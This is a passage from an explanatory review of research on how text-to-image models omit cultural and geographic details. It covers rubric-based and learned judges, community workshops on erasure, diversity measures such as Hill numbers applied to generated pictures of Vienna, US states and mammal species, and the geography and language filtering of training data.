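People also had trouble applying the rubrics. The second annotators were researchers who hadn't taken part in the workshops. They agreed with the first annotators on 88 to 100 per cent of the pictures for five objects, but on only 64 per cent for the guide cane. One took "sections that are a white color" to mean at least two sections. Another took the ban on "heavy embellishments" on the saree to cover all decoration, although workshop participants had accepted patterns woven into the gold border. The facilitators remembered details of what participants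 meant that were missing from the written criteria.

### Scores that don't use a list

Most automatic measures of image quality don't use a community's list. Nayak and colleagues used rank correlation to compare several of these measures with the human ratings in CulturalFrames. The correlation is 1 if two sets of scores put the pictures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

UnifiedReward was the best measure of how well a picture matched its prompt, with a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings. VIEScore, which prompts GPT-4o for a score and an explanation, reached 0.30. The correlation between human raters was only 0.38, so the best measures came fairly close to the level of human agreement, though that level was low.

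VIEScore's explanations were less convincing than its scores. Four language models compared the explanations with the reasons people had given and rated the match 2.19 out of 5 on average. The researchers checked 100 of these ratings by hand and found them sound. VIEScore can evidently mark a picture down for something that didn't bother the people who rated it.

Another measure, TIFA, turns the prompt into questions and has a model answer them from the picture. It did worse, and Nayak and colleagues suggest this is because the questions cover only what the prompt mentions. For example, TIFA doesn't ask about a sacred fire unless the prompt mentions one.

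The team gave VIEScore the guidelines they had written for human raters, which explain unstated expectations, and its correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.32. Training made a larger difference. UnifiedReward is a general vision model that its developers trained further on human judgements of images, and the original model's correlation was only 0.17. That training had not focused on culture, so it was still unclear how much a judge could gain from training that did.

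### A judge trained on cultural ratings

In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) trained a small reward model on the CulturalFrames ratings. The model gives each picture a single number that should be higher for pictures people prefer. Developers can use these numbers to train an image model.

The training data consisted of pairs of pictures from the same prompt, one of which people had rated higher. If the model gives the preferred picture a reward of *r*₁ and the other *r*₂, the probability it assigns to the human choice is

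*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Training adjusts the model to make this probability as high as possible across the pairs. In one example, the model gave rewards of 1.14 and 0.44 to two pictures of children playing taiko drums at a Japanese festival. The difference of 0.70 gives an estimated probability of about 67 per cent that people would prefer the first picture.

Chang and Chen added two features to help with unstated details. The first is a fixed instruction for the model to consider family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals. The second is a change to the network that gives its last stage access to an early, detailed representation of the picture, because small objects can get lost in later stages.

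The finished model picked the preferred picture 83.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for VQAScore, an existing measure, 72.5 per cent for GPT-4o, and 52.6 per cent for CLIPScore, which is little better than chance. The new model takes 0.21 seconds per picture, while VQAScore takes 2.82.

The lead over the other measures is less impressive than it looks. Chang and Chen describe the evaluation as covering 3,323 pairs, but they set aside only about 15 per cent, roughly 500, for the final test. They had also removed pairs with close human scores, which are the hardest to judge, and they acknowledge that the other measures were not trained on this kind of data.

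It is also unclear how well the model detects missing cultural details, because the pairs include ordinary failures to follow the prompt. In one pair, the rejected picture didn't show the church specified in the prompt. Chang and Chen classify the drum example as a cultural failure, but the rater's complaint was partly that the sticks didn't hit the drums. A fairer test would use only pairs in which the worse picture lacked something not stated in the prompt.

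### When the judge and the image model have the same gap

Image models and automated judges both learn largely from pictures and text on the internet. If very few of those pictures show koko, the Ghanaian porridge, an image model might draw a generic bowl of oatmeal, and a judge with the same gap in its training would have little basis for rejecting it. The judge's scores would be most misleading for the dishes that the image model draws worst. Johnson and colleagues raise this problem for judges trained mainly on Western pictures and ask whether better rubrics could overcome it.

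Their results suggest that rubrics can solve part of the problem. A written criterion can supply a fact the judge doesn't have, for example that a mridangam needs a black disc, but it cannot make the judge see the image more accurately. GPT-4o was given the rule about braille cells and still accepted most of the invalid braille.

Missing training pictures may not explain that error, because counting tiny dots may be hard for a vision model whatever it was trained on. Testing the model on photographs of real notetakers, some with the dots digitally rearranged, would help separate the two explanations. The judge was also too strict about pallanguzhi, so it isn't always lenient with unfamiliar objects.

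Nayak and colleagues' experiment with longer prompts is open to the same objection. Flux scored higher after Gemini added details to the prompts, but the scores came from VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o. If Gemini and GPT-4o had the same incomplete information about an Iranian festival, the score could rise without the pictures looking any better to Iranians.

Training on human ratings partly solves this problem, because it adds knowledge from outside the original data. But the ratings that Chang and Chen used come from ten countries, and Ghana is not one of them. They concede that how well their model recognizes rare objects depends on what the underlying model had already learned. They haven't yet used it to train an image model. Its errors would matter more if they did, because scores from a model that can't read braille would not teach an image model to produce real braille.

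### Asking people what erasure means

A list can show that something is missing, but whether its absence is erasure depends on a definition, and researchers usually write both the list and the definition. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) asked 23 people in New York to test a definition by Corvi and colleagues, in which speech that erases a group takes power from it by blurring real differences.

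The six two-hour workshops dealt with language, not pictures. Participants described relevant experiences before they heard the word "erasure", then wrote their own definitions and examples. They sorted statements into erasure, other harm and no harm. After that, they read the researchers' definition and discussed longer scenarios involving AI.

Participants largely agreed with the definition. One man had said he was Taiwanese and been told he was Chinese, which fitted it well. But participants often classed "No one has held a white man back" as harmful but not erasure, because of white men's position in society. They didn't regard a women-only event as erasure unless the announcement told trans women to make their own spaces "instead of invading ours", because that denied that trans women are women.

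Participants also described kinds of erasure that the definition handles poorly. One said it would be erasure if a system asked for love stories was still writing about heterosexual couples after 100 requests. A scheme that classifies single utterances could miss this pattern. Another participant objected to companies that repackaged the Chinese game mahjong and sold it as an original creation. Nguyen and colleagues recommend expanding the definition to include this failure to credit a culture's contributions.

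The researchers were more hesitant about a complaint that labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" erase people by dismissing them, because these labels refer to political positions, not marginalised groups. They kept the final say throughout and state that they didn't intend to give participants full authority over the definition. One researcher, who had helped write the original, checked the team's reading of the theory but didn't take part in analysing what participants said.

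The workshops were open to any adult with experience of AI or online media. Most participants were under 35, and the group leaned liberal. Their views help find weaknesses in a general definition, but can't replace the views of blind people or Keralites on how a picture should look. The team did not build a test from the revised definition.

### Who should write the list

Specialists are an obvious choice to write the list of what should be in the picture. In the workshops that Kiden and colleagues held, 29 of the 34 participants described themselves as experts in a relevant subject, such as cultural studies or AI. Some proposed that companies hire historians, anthropologists and local artists to check training data and pictures. But experts also argued for going back to communities, on the grounds that heritage belongs to them and they know it best.

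The two kinds of authority cover different questions. An expert can say that pictures of braille notetakers are accurate with either a braille or a QWERTY keyboard, since both kinds exist. Blind participants in Johnson and colleagues' workshops consistently preferred pictures with the braille keyboard, because it emphasises touch and supports campaigns for public spending on accessible technology. Technical knowledge could not have supplied that preference. The final rubric accepts both keyboards as accurate but does not record which one participants preferred.

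Researchers who consult a community still have to decide who belongs to it. Nayak and colleagues mostly required raters to live in the country they were judging, and Johnson and colleagues required their Indian participants to live in India. Both rules exclude emigrants. In Kiden and colleagues' study, by contrast, the first people to judge each culture's pictures were researchers at British universities.

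Residents are more likely to know what people at home eat and wear now. Emigrants, like the Bangladeshi who had grown up being taken for an Indian, may be more aware of how outsiders confuse their culture with a neighbour's. None of these studies compared residents' lists with emigrants' lists, so they cannot show how much the choice between the two groups matters.

Voting settles disagreements within a group but disadvantages its minorities. For example, CulturalFrames' two-out-of-three rule for keeping prompts could exclude prompts about a custom known mainly to a small religious community. The Dalit academic who noticed that the Diwali depicted was upper-caste could easily have been outvoted.

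Johnson and colleagues avoided a vote on the red tape on the cane by leaving it out of the rubric, so a cane doesn't fail for having the tape or for lacking it. But the tape may be the most important thing in the picture for a deafblind person, and the rubric cannot detect its absence. The researchers acknowledge that removing contested features risks repeating the views of a dominant group.

### Whether a fixed list can represent a culture

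Kiden and colleagues originally meant to turn a long list of cultural elements into a benchmark. Workshop participants added items such as gait, hairstyles and tribal marks. But several participants, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against any "universal test", because what belongs in a picture depends on its purpose and who is judging it.

Some reactions are also hard to turn into criteria. A Swiss participant found all the generated images "kind of off" but couldn't say why. Others worried that an assessment relying heavily on countable items could be rigged, so that pictures scored well while the community still disliked them. The team decided to combine scores with open discussion, drawing on what Rida Qadri and others call "thick evaluation", in which people interpret pictures together and the researchers record their disagreements.

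The main reply is that nobody can hold a discussion in every community each time a model is released, whereas a program can easily reapply a rubric. Developers release new models often, and Johnson and colleagues point out that the companies would have to deal with thousands of communities. Johnson and colleagues don't claim that their lists are universal, and they expect that workshops in Tanzania might produce a different rubric for a guide cane. A written list also gives critics something specific to object to. For example, someone who thinks a Kasavu saree can be silk can point to the criterion that rules it out.

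To save work, Johnson and colleagues suggest showing community members a language model's list and holding full workshops only if the list is badly wrong. This might have been enough for the saree. But Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people who saw a finished scheme tended to say it looked reasonable, and they advise researchers to ask explicitly what is missing. A quick review might catch the notetaker's unwanted screen, which is on the page, but miss the absence of the mridangam's black disc.

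The work also takes time from people who may not benefit. British participants received £75 for a session of up to 90 minutes, while Indian participants received 500 rupees, or about £5, for two hours. Some participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops feared that companies would take cultural knowledge and leave communities with no control over it.

Johnson and colleagues wrote rubrics for single objects named in a prompt, and they say that more complex scenes need further work. A rubric that passes or fails each picture also doesn't suit open requests, where the question is how often an element such as a gele appears across many pictures.

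## Counts of what appears when the request is open

Researchers run an open prompt, such as "an image of Vienna", many times, count what appears in the images, and compare the counts with something in the real world. Most studies of this kind deal with buildings, landscapes and animals.

### Thirty pictures of Vienna

Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, gave the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" to five OpenAI image models, 30 times each. They ran it another 30 times through GPT-4o, which rewrites the prompt and passes it to one of the image models. They noted the main landmark in each of the 180 pictures, defined as the one in the foreground.

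St Stephen's Cathedral was the most common landmark for every model. GPT Image 1 drew it in 29 of its 30 pictures, and the other showed the Karlskirche, a baroque church. The Riesenrad, Vienna's giant Ferris wheel, was not the main landmark in any of the 180 pictures. Neither was the Musikverein, the concert hall that hosts the New Year's Concert.

### Measuring variety

The number of different landmarks is a poor measure of variety. Suppose that 70 of 100 pictures of a city show a cathedral, 20 show a palace and 10 show a Ferris wheel. Three landmarks appear, but a viewer would mostly see the cathedral. Ecologists have the same problem with a forest in which nine trees out of ten belong to one species. They use Hill numbers, which convert an uneven mixture into the number of equally common species that would be just as varied. The formula is

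*D* = (Σ *p*^*q*)^(1 ÷ (1 − *q*))

where *p* is the share of each landmark, Σ means adding up over all the landmarks, and *q* is the order. The higher the order, the less the rare landmarks count.

At order 0, every landmark counts equally, so the Hill number is 3. At order 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, so ecologists use the value it approaches, which is e to the power of the Shannon entropy. The entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, or 0.80 for these pictures, and the Hill number is about 2.2. At order 2, it is 1 ÷ (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.9. The 0.54 is the chance that two pictures picked at random show the same landmark. If the pictures were split evenly between two landmarks, that chance would be 0.5, so this city's pictures are slightly less varied than an even split.

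The table applies the order 2 formula to the pictures of Vienna, leaving out those without an identifiable Viennese landmark.

| Model | Pictures with a Viennese landmark | Pictures of St Stephen's | Different landmarks | Hill number of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 20 | 14 | 4 | 1.9 |
| DALL-E 3 | 27 | 22 | 3 | 1.5 |
| GPT Image 1 | 30 | 29 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GPT Image 1 Mini | 30 | 19 | 4 | 2.1 |
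| GPT Image 1.5 | 30 | 18 | 4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o with GPT Image 1 or Mini | 30 | 21 | 6 | 2.0 |

Liu, Janowicz and Karimi report that DALL-E 2, the oldest model, had the most even spread of landmarks, but this seems to be a side effect of its failures. Ten of its pictures had no identifiable Viennese landmark, and some of these showed Milan Cathedral or Brussels Town Hall instead. The Hill number calculation appears to treat these ten as one more kind of landmark. Without them, GPT Image 1.5, the newest model, has the highest Hill number.

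With so few pictures, the difference between 1.9 and 2.4 could easily be due to chance. The drop from 29 cathedrals with GPT Image 1 to 18 with GPT Image 1.5 is much harder to explain by chance. Variety therefore fell with one release and recovered with the next. The researchers are right that a newer model isn't necessarily more varied, but these results give little support to their warning of a possible "diversity collapse".

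They also found more variety in the rewritten prompts than in the pictures. The Danube was the first landmark mentioned in seven of DALL-E 3's 30 rewritten prompts, but it was never the main landmark in a picture. The comparison is not quite fair, because a picture that matched such a prompt might still show the river in the background.

### When the landmarks are alike

A Hill number rises by the same amount whether a model adds a second church or a football stadium. The Leinster-Cobbold measure corrects for this by giving each pair of items a similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Ecologists can base the similarity on genes, shared traits or the classification of species, as Leinster explains in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020).

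At order 2, the measure is 1 divided by the average similarity of two pictures picked at random. In the example with the cathedral, palace and wheel, two pictures match exactly with probability 0.54. If any two different landmarks have a similarity of 0.2, the average is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.2 = 0.632, and the measure is about 1.6. If different landmarks have no similarity, the measure is the ordinary Hill number, about 1.9.

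For Vienna, the researchers calculated the similarity between two landmarks as 1 ÷ (1 + *d*), where *d* is the number of links between their Wikidata entries. St Stephen's is three links from the Karlskirche, which gives 0.25, and four from the State Opera, which gives 0.20. Most people would see a much larger difference between a church and an opera house than the one between these scores. All the similarities between different landmarks were between 0.20 and 0.33, so the adjustment lowered every model's score but did little to separate churches from other buildings.

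### "USA" as a big city

*AI's Blind Spots* (Beneduce, Luca and Lepri, 2026) prompted two open models, FLUX 1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for street-view photos of every US state, every state capital and simply "USA". Each model made 15,150 pictures, 150 per prompt.

The team compared whole sets of pictures without listing what was in them. A vision model, DINOv2, turned each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar objects, layouts and textures got similar lists. The team then calculated the Fréchet distance between sets. If each picture were a single number, this distance would be the squared difference between the sets' averages plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. It is small only when the sets are similar in both their typical picture and how much their pictures vary.

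When the prompt named a state, the models usually drew something suitable. FLUX's images of Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah formed a separate desert group. But "USA" mostly produced dense city streets. Stable Diffusion's "USA" images were at a distance of 414 from its Illinois images and 3,353 from its Arizona images. Both models could draw a plausible Juneau, the small capital of Alaska, yet Juneau was among the five capitals furthest from Stable Diffusion's "USA". This omission differs from that of the Ghanaian banku, which came out as a bank, because the models can draw Juneau but don't draw anything like it unless the user asks.

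"Big city" is only a rough description of what the models draw for "USA". The state capitals closest to FLUX's "USA" pictures were Madison, Raleigh and Jackson, none of them a huge city, while California and Florida, two of the most urban states, were among the five furthest states. Palm trees may have affected the distances as much as city size did. Even a perfectly mixed set of American scenes would be some distance from any single state. A more direct test would compare the "USA" pictures with a pool containing equal numbers of pictures from all 50 states.

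The models depicted some small state capitals wrongly even when the prompt named them. FLUX generated European-looking buildings for Frankfort, Kentucky; Montpelier, Vermont; and Pierre, South Dakota. Stable Diffusion generated ancient Greek ones for Olympia, Washington. The city names probably caused these errors, as the word "Ewe" did in a student's prompt for a surgeon.

### Roofs, roads and hills in 16 countries

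In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted specific features in pictures made by four open models. They generated 160,000 pictures of ten everyday things, including houses, cars, chairs and plates of food, in 16 countries. Each model made 250 pictures of each thing in each country, from prompts such as "a photo of a car in Nigeria".

Language models wrote multiple-choice questions about each thing and its background, such as what kind of road is visible. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered them from the pictures. In a check of 240 questions, its answers matched the majority view of three people 86 per cent of the time. Because some questions have more possible answers than others, the team rescaled the Hill number of order 1 to run from 0 to 1:

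score = (*D* − 1) ÷ (*A* − 1)

where *A* is the number of possible answers. The score is 0 if every picture gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. The cathedral, palace and wheel would score about 0.6.

Some features hardly varied among images of the same country. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, 99 per cent of Egyptian houses were made of stone and 88 per cent of British houses were made of brick. Across the four models, 77 per cent of the pictures of cars in Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85 per cent of the pictures of cars in the United States showed a paved road.

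The generated pictures averaged 0.44 for variety in the objects' appearance and 0.31 for variety in their backgrounds. Basu and colleagues also scored GeoDE, a collection of real photographs contributed by people in many countries, and got 0.60 and 0.42. The generated pictures therefore scored about a quarter lower than the photographs on both measures. This comparison is the strongest part of the study, because a low score alone could mean that most houses in a country really are alike.

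Gemini also rated how wealthy each scene looked, from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxurious). Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.3, and pictures of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.5. Variety didn't follow the wealth ratings. Averaged over appearance, background, wealth and upkeep, pictures of Egypt, Colombia, Turkey and Spain were among the most varied, and pictures of Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and India were the least varied. Egypt ranked highest even though nearly all the Egyptian houses from one model were stone, so a high average can hide an almost complete omission.

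The study's claim about mountains is weaker. Hills or mountains appeared in 12 per cent of pictures on average, ranging from 1 per cent for Nigeria to 24 per cent for Turkey, and the researchers call this under-representation. But the prompts asked for things like cars and shopfronts, and few photographs of shopfronts include mountains. Without the equivalent figure for photographs, we can't tell whether 12 per cent is too low or too high.

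### Places without a postcard view

A model has less to work with when a town has no famous landmark. Virginia Tech (2026) describes a study of Blacksburg, the small Virginia town that is home to the university. The researchers had DALL-E 2, a model from 2022, draw Blacksburg, Richmond, Virginia Beach and Washington, D.C., and 129 people rated the results. The larger places were more recognisable. Some pictures of Blacksburg had the right low hills, but none of the university buildings had Hokie Stone, the local limestone that covers much of the real campus. Long-term residents judged the pictures more harshly than newcomers did.

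Jiří Philippe Janda (2025), in *North Bohemia as a Low-Resource Visual Context*, calls this kind of loss "regional invisibility". He argues that the character of North Bohemia, an industrial region of the Czech Republic, lies in housing estates, rows of garages, patched asphalt and improvised signs, which people seldom photograph for a wide audience. A model asked for such a place produces a tidy, pleasant town that could be anywhere in Europe. The result isn't a caricature, so an outsider would probably notice nothing wrong.

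Janda wrote 13 prompts for everyday scenes, most of them set in the 1990s, and made two pictures of each with four models. He gave every picture 0, 1 or 2 points for each of eight distortions, such as lost local signage, missing clutter and postcard prettiness, for a maximum of 16. Midjourney v7 averaged 7.5, FLUX.2 Max 3.9, and GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro 2.4 each. Midjourney filled shop signs with meaningless letters and drew a village that looked Scandinavian. The other three models never put a scene in the wrong region and mostly lost small details. Nano Banana Pro put readable Czech on a row of garages, including a no-entry notice and an owner's name.

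These scores are one person's judgement, and Janda did not compare the pictures with photographs. He also wrote much of what he was looking for into his prompts, such as "scattered everyday clutter" and an "ordinary documentary" style. His results therefore show that some recent models can draw an unglamorous place on request. The prompt "a town in North Bohemia" alone would better test what they draw by default.

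Landscapes can also become generic. In *Stable Rivers*, Kupferschmidt, Binns and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make 30 pictures of a river for each of 16 countries. Mountains were the most common setting, even for countries with many kinds of terrain. In some pictures, the model added a national flag, a traditional building or a local animal to the riverbank. These additions link the picture to the country but don't make the river itself look more like the rivers there.

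### Which bear appears for "bear"

Studying animals avoids some of the arguments about culture, because biologists largely agree on what the species are. Yoshioka, Hirao and Takamura (2026) studied mammals in *Text-to-Imageモデルにおける生物画像生成の地理的バイアス*, a Japanese conference paper on geographical bias in pictures of living things. They took the scientific names of 5,853 species, had a language model supply the everyday English name for each, and kept 168 names that cover more than one species, such as "bear", "camel" and "mouse".

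Three models made 100 pictures for each name, and Nano-Banana, a Google model, made 50. GPT-4o then picked the species in each picture from a list of species that share the name. "Bear" produced only grizzly bears, "camel" only one-humped camels, and "elephant" African elephants but no Asian ones. Names such as "tamarin" and "ground squirrel" produced many species.

The team compared these results with records in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a database of where and when people have observed each species. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of shares are. It is

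*JSD* = *H*(*M*) − ½*H*(*G*) − ½*H*(*O*)

where *G* is the species' shares of the generated pictures, *O* is their shares of the observations, *M* is the average of the two, and *H* is Shannon entropy. If *G* and *O* favour different species, their average is a more even mixture than either, which makes *H*(*M*) larger. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for sets with no species in common.

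If a model draws only African elephants, its divergence is 0 from a region where every record is of an African elephant, and 1 from a region where every record is of an Asian one. If a region's records are half and half, perhaps because of its zoos, the average of the model's and the region's distributions is 75 per cent African and 25 per cent Asian, with an entropy of 0.81. The divergence is that entropy minus half the model's entropy (0) and half the region's (0.5), which is 0.31.

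The table gives the average divergence over all the names, along with the number of species that each model drew.

| Model | Species drawn | Europe | North America | Oceania | Africa | South America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 (2022) | 567 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 480 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
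| Qwen-Image (2025) | 369 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Nano-Banana (2025) | 368 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

All four models were closest to Europe and furthest from Asia. Yoshioka and colleagues attribute this to training pictures from the web. They describe the models as biased towards the English-speaking world, although most Europeans don't speak English as their first language.

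The number of species in each region may explain part of the gap. If a model draws only one species, its divergence is 0.31 from a region where that species is one of two equally common ones, and 0.76 from a region where it is one of ten. Europe has far fewer kinds of mammal than Asia, so a model that always draws one species per name would tend to look closer to Europe even if it had no preference for European animals. Comparing the regions only on names with similar numbers of recorded species in each would help to separate this effect from a preference for European animals.

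The newer models drew fewer species, though Nano-Banana also made only half as many pictures. In tests by Basu and colleagues, the score for the appearance of things similarly fell from 0.51 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.40 for version 3.5. GPT Image 1.5's pictures of Vienna are an exception, so newer training methods commonly, but not inevitably, reduce variety.

Poor drawing may also have made the older models look more varied than they were. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) found that Stable Diffusion's fiddler crabs mostly lacked the male's single enlarged claw and varied more than members of one species should. If a squirrel has no clear markings, GPT-4o has to guess its species, and it could label similar squirrels as several different species.

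The models could draw many of the missing species when given more specific prompts. Qwen-Image drew a two-humped camel when the researchers used its scientific name or added a description of it to "camel". As with Juneau, the model had learned the specific subject but did not connect it strongly enough with the general word.

### What a count of zero can show

Suppose that none of Nano-Banana's 50 elephants is Asian. The model might still draw one occasionally. As with the geles in Lagos, if the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* pictures is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing none:

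*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ *n*)

The limit is 9.5 per cent for 30 pictures, 5.8 per cent for 50, 3 per cent for 100 and 1.2 per cent for 250. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. A simpler version for samples larger than 30 is 3 ÷ *n*, which gives 6 per cent for 50 pictures.

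A zero is therefore evidence of omission only if there was reason to expect a rate above the limit. About one camel in twenty has two humps, which is above the 3 per cent limit for a hundred pictures, so a hundred pictures showing only one-humped camels are good evidence of omission. For 30 pictures the limit is 10 per cent, and nobody would expect the Musikverein in that many pictures of Vienna, so its absence from any one model's 30 pictures proves very little.

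The calculation assumes that each picture is an independent attempt. If an app reuses stored work, fifty near-copies could amount to little more than one observation. The Vienna team tried to avoid this by starting a new session each time. The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed the item if it had appeared. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no side effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and the same advice applies to pictures. The Vienna team recorded only the main landmark, so it would not have counted a Musikverein behind the cathedral.

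Some counts of zero are unavoidable. In the mammal study, the name "mouse" covers 1,479 species, so at least 1,379 of them had to be missing from a model's 100 pictures.

### Choosing what to compare the counts with

Alaska has about 0.2 per cent of the population of the United States and 16 per cent of its land. If 150 pictures of "USA" were distributed by population, Alaska would usually get none. It would get three if every state had an equal share, and about 24 if the pictures were distributed by land area. A set without Alaska could therefore accurately reflect where Americans live but still give a poor picture of what the country looks like.

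Each kind of comparison has faults. Comparing against population, as Schwöbel and colleagues did with numbers of English speakers, favours places that already have many people. Sightings of animals depend on where observers go. Kupferschmidt and colleagues describe a "cottage effect", in which volunteers record too many attractive lakes near towns and holiday spots. GBIF also includes museum specimens and zoo animals, so an elephant in a European zoo can count as a European record.

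Photographs show what people choose to photograph. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) examined ImageNet, a collection long used to train vision models, and found that 62 per cent of its pictures of a "jay" show the blue jay, one of 49 species. A model that matched ImageNet would look accurate when compared with it, yet still leave out most of the world's jays. Similarly, many of the cathedrals in generated images of Vienna would seem justified when compared with visitors' photographs, though they might not when compared with residents' photographs.

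Equal shares can be the least realistic target, even though they seem neutral. Hill numbers are highest when everything is equally common, so treating a higher number as better makes equal shares the ideal. Basu and colleagues explicitly adopt this ideal for wealth because they think pictures should cover the full range of living conditions. A perfect score would require as many luxurious scenes as impoverished ones, which would be inaccurate for any country.

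Sometimes the choice of baseline hardly matters. In a sample of 12 million captioned pictures from Stable Diffusion's training data, Kupferschmidt and colleagues found 1,703 captions with both "Iceland" and "river" but only three with "Nigeria" and "river". Nigeria has over 200 million people, about nine times Iceland's land area, and one of Africa's major rivers. It is under-represented whether the baseline is population, land area or an equal share for each country.

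In other cases, the right comparison depends on what the pictures are for. The mammal researchers imagine a science lesson in which children see only one-humped camels and conclude that all camels have one hump. A teacher needs pictures of both species, even if one is rare. A tourist board may be happy with pictures of the cathedral, but Vienna has been adopting image generation for public consultations about urban planning, and ordinary streets matter more there than the cathedral does.

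A famous icon can crowd out nearly everything else because a picture has only one foreground. If a cathedral is in the foreground of 97 per cent of the pictures, all the other sights share the remaining 3 per cent. Ten sights with equal shares would each appear about once in 300 pictures, so a user who asked for four or five pictures would almost certainly not see a given sight.

Greater variety among the icons would not necessarily help. About a quarter of Vienna's residents live in municipal housing, much of it in large estates well known in architectural history. Among the main landmarks in the 180 pictures, the only block of flats was the Hundertwasserhaus, a brightly painted tourist attraction, which appeared once. A model that divided its pictures equally between the cathedral, the opera and three palaces would have a Hill number of 5, more than twice that of GPT Image 1.5, but would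 still show no ordinary housing.

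## Experiments on where the missing elements are lost

Counting can show that Vienna's municipal housing is missing from a set of generated pictures, but not why. The training pictures may rarely include it. The model may have learned what it looks like but not draw it when the prompt says only "Vienna". Or a language model may have rewritten the prompt to include the cathedral. Each cause needs a different fix, and researchers have begun to test the causes separately.

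### Which countries the captions name

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied three large public collections of training pictures, including the English part of Re-LAION, a cleaned-up version of the collection used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. They chose 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads, beaches and wedding dresses, and took up to a million captions for each. A language model picked out the place names and used a geographical database to identify the countries. This can be difficult because Cambridge may be in England or Massachusetts, and "Buffalo" may be an animal. On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91 per cent of the countries the model identified were correct, and it found 93 per cent of the countries it should have identified.

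The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48 per cent of the captions that named a place. South American countries accounted for 1.8 per cent and African countries for 3.8 per cent, although almost a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. The average correlation between a country's share and the size of its economy was 0.82. In Re-LAION, the correlation between share and population was only 0.26.

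Population is a poor standard for beaches or mountains, so for eight subjects the team looked up how many each country has. They called a country under-represented if its share of the captions was less than two-thirds of its real-world share, and over-represented if it was more than one and a half times that share. On average, 34 per cent of countries were under-represented in Re-LAION and 32 per cent were over-represented. The United States was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented.

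More than half of the captions included no place name, including 83 per cent of Re-LAION's captions about kitchens. A model can learn about kitchens, but not about Ghana, from a photograph of a kitchen in Accra captioned "modern kitchen". A collection may therefore contain many pictures from a country that do not help a model draw that country on request. Adding place names to captions might help as much as adding pictures, but the team tested neither.

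More pictures of a country don't always mean more varied ones. To measure variety, Basu and colleagues compared every picture of a subject in one country with every other and put the similarities in a grid. They then calculated the Vendi score:

*V* = e^(−Σ *λ* ln *λ*)

where the *λ* are the eigenvalues of the grid, scaled to add up to 1. Like a Hill number, the score gives an effective number of different pictures. It is 1 if all the pictures are identical, and 100 if a hundred pictures have nothing in common. The correlation between a country's number of pictures and their variety was moderate, at 0.54. Norway had more pictures than Mexico but less variety, because the Norwegian ones mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges.

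The team also used Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained on this collection's English-captioned pictures, to generate 250 pictures of each subject in each country. The real photographs were 2.7 times as varied. Many generated pictures resembled a real photograph of the same subject and country, but hardly any real photographs resembled a generated picture. Framing explains part of the gap, because the model often drew close-ups, while web photographs show things in many settings. But the same pattern appeared on every continent, including those with plenty of training pictures, so a shortage of pictures cannot fully explain it, and the model evidently loses some of the variety in its training pictures.

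These figures cover houses and roads but not koko or geles. The researchers deliberately left out food and festivals, which vary across cultures.

### What filters remove before training

Pictures of South America are scarce partly because developers choose English captions. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South American countries account for 26.4 per cent of the places named, so a developer who keeps only English captions probably discards a large part of the web's pictures of the continent. These pictures can be lost even without a rule about language. Developers often use a model to select the pairs of pictures and captions for training, and *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) warns that a model that favours English will discard useful pairs in other languages.

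Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, measured the effect by training image-recognition models similar to CLIP. Some models learned only from pictures with English captions, some from pictures with captions in any language, and some from the same worldwide pictures with all the captions translated into English. Each model was trained on the same number of image-caption pairs, 10 billion.

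The English-only models identified 43.8 per cent of landmarks from around the world, compared with 49.5 per cent for the models with translated captions. A typical mistake was to take the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, much as an image generator replaces a kora with a guitar. The models with translated captions were also slightly better at recognising household objects from many countries (50.0 per cent against 48.5), and the gap between the richest and poorest homes narrowed from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points. But their accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test, was lower (68.2 per cent against 70.4), so a developer who looked only at ImageNet would conclude that the English filter was an improvement.

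Removing the filter raised accuracy for things that Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese speakers had chosen as important in their cultures. Accuracy stayed about the same for things that Tamil and Swahili speakers had chosen, possibly because the web has too few captioned pictures of them in any language.

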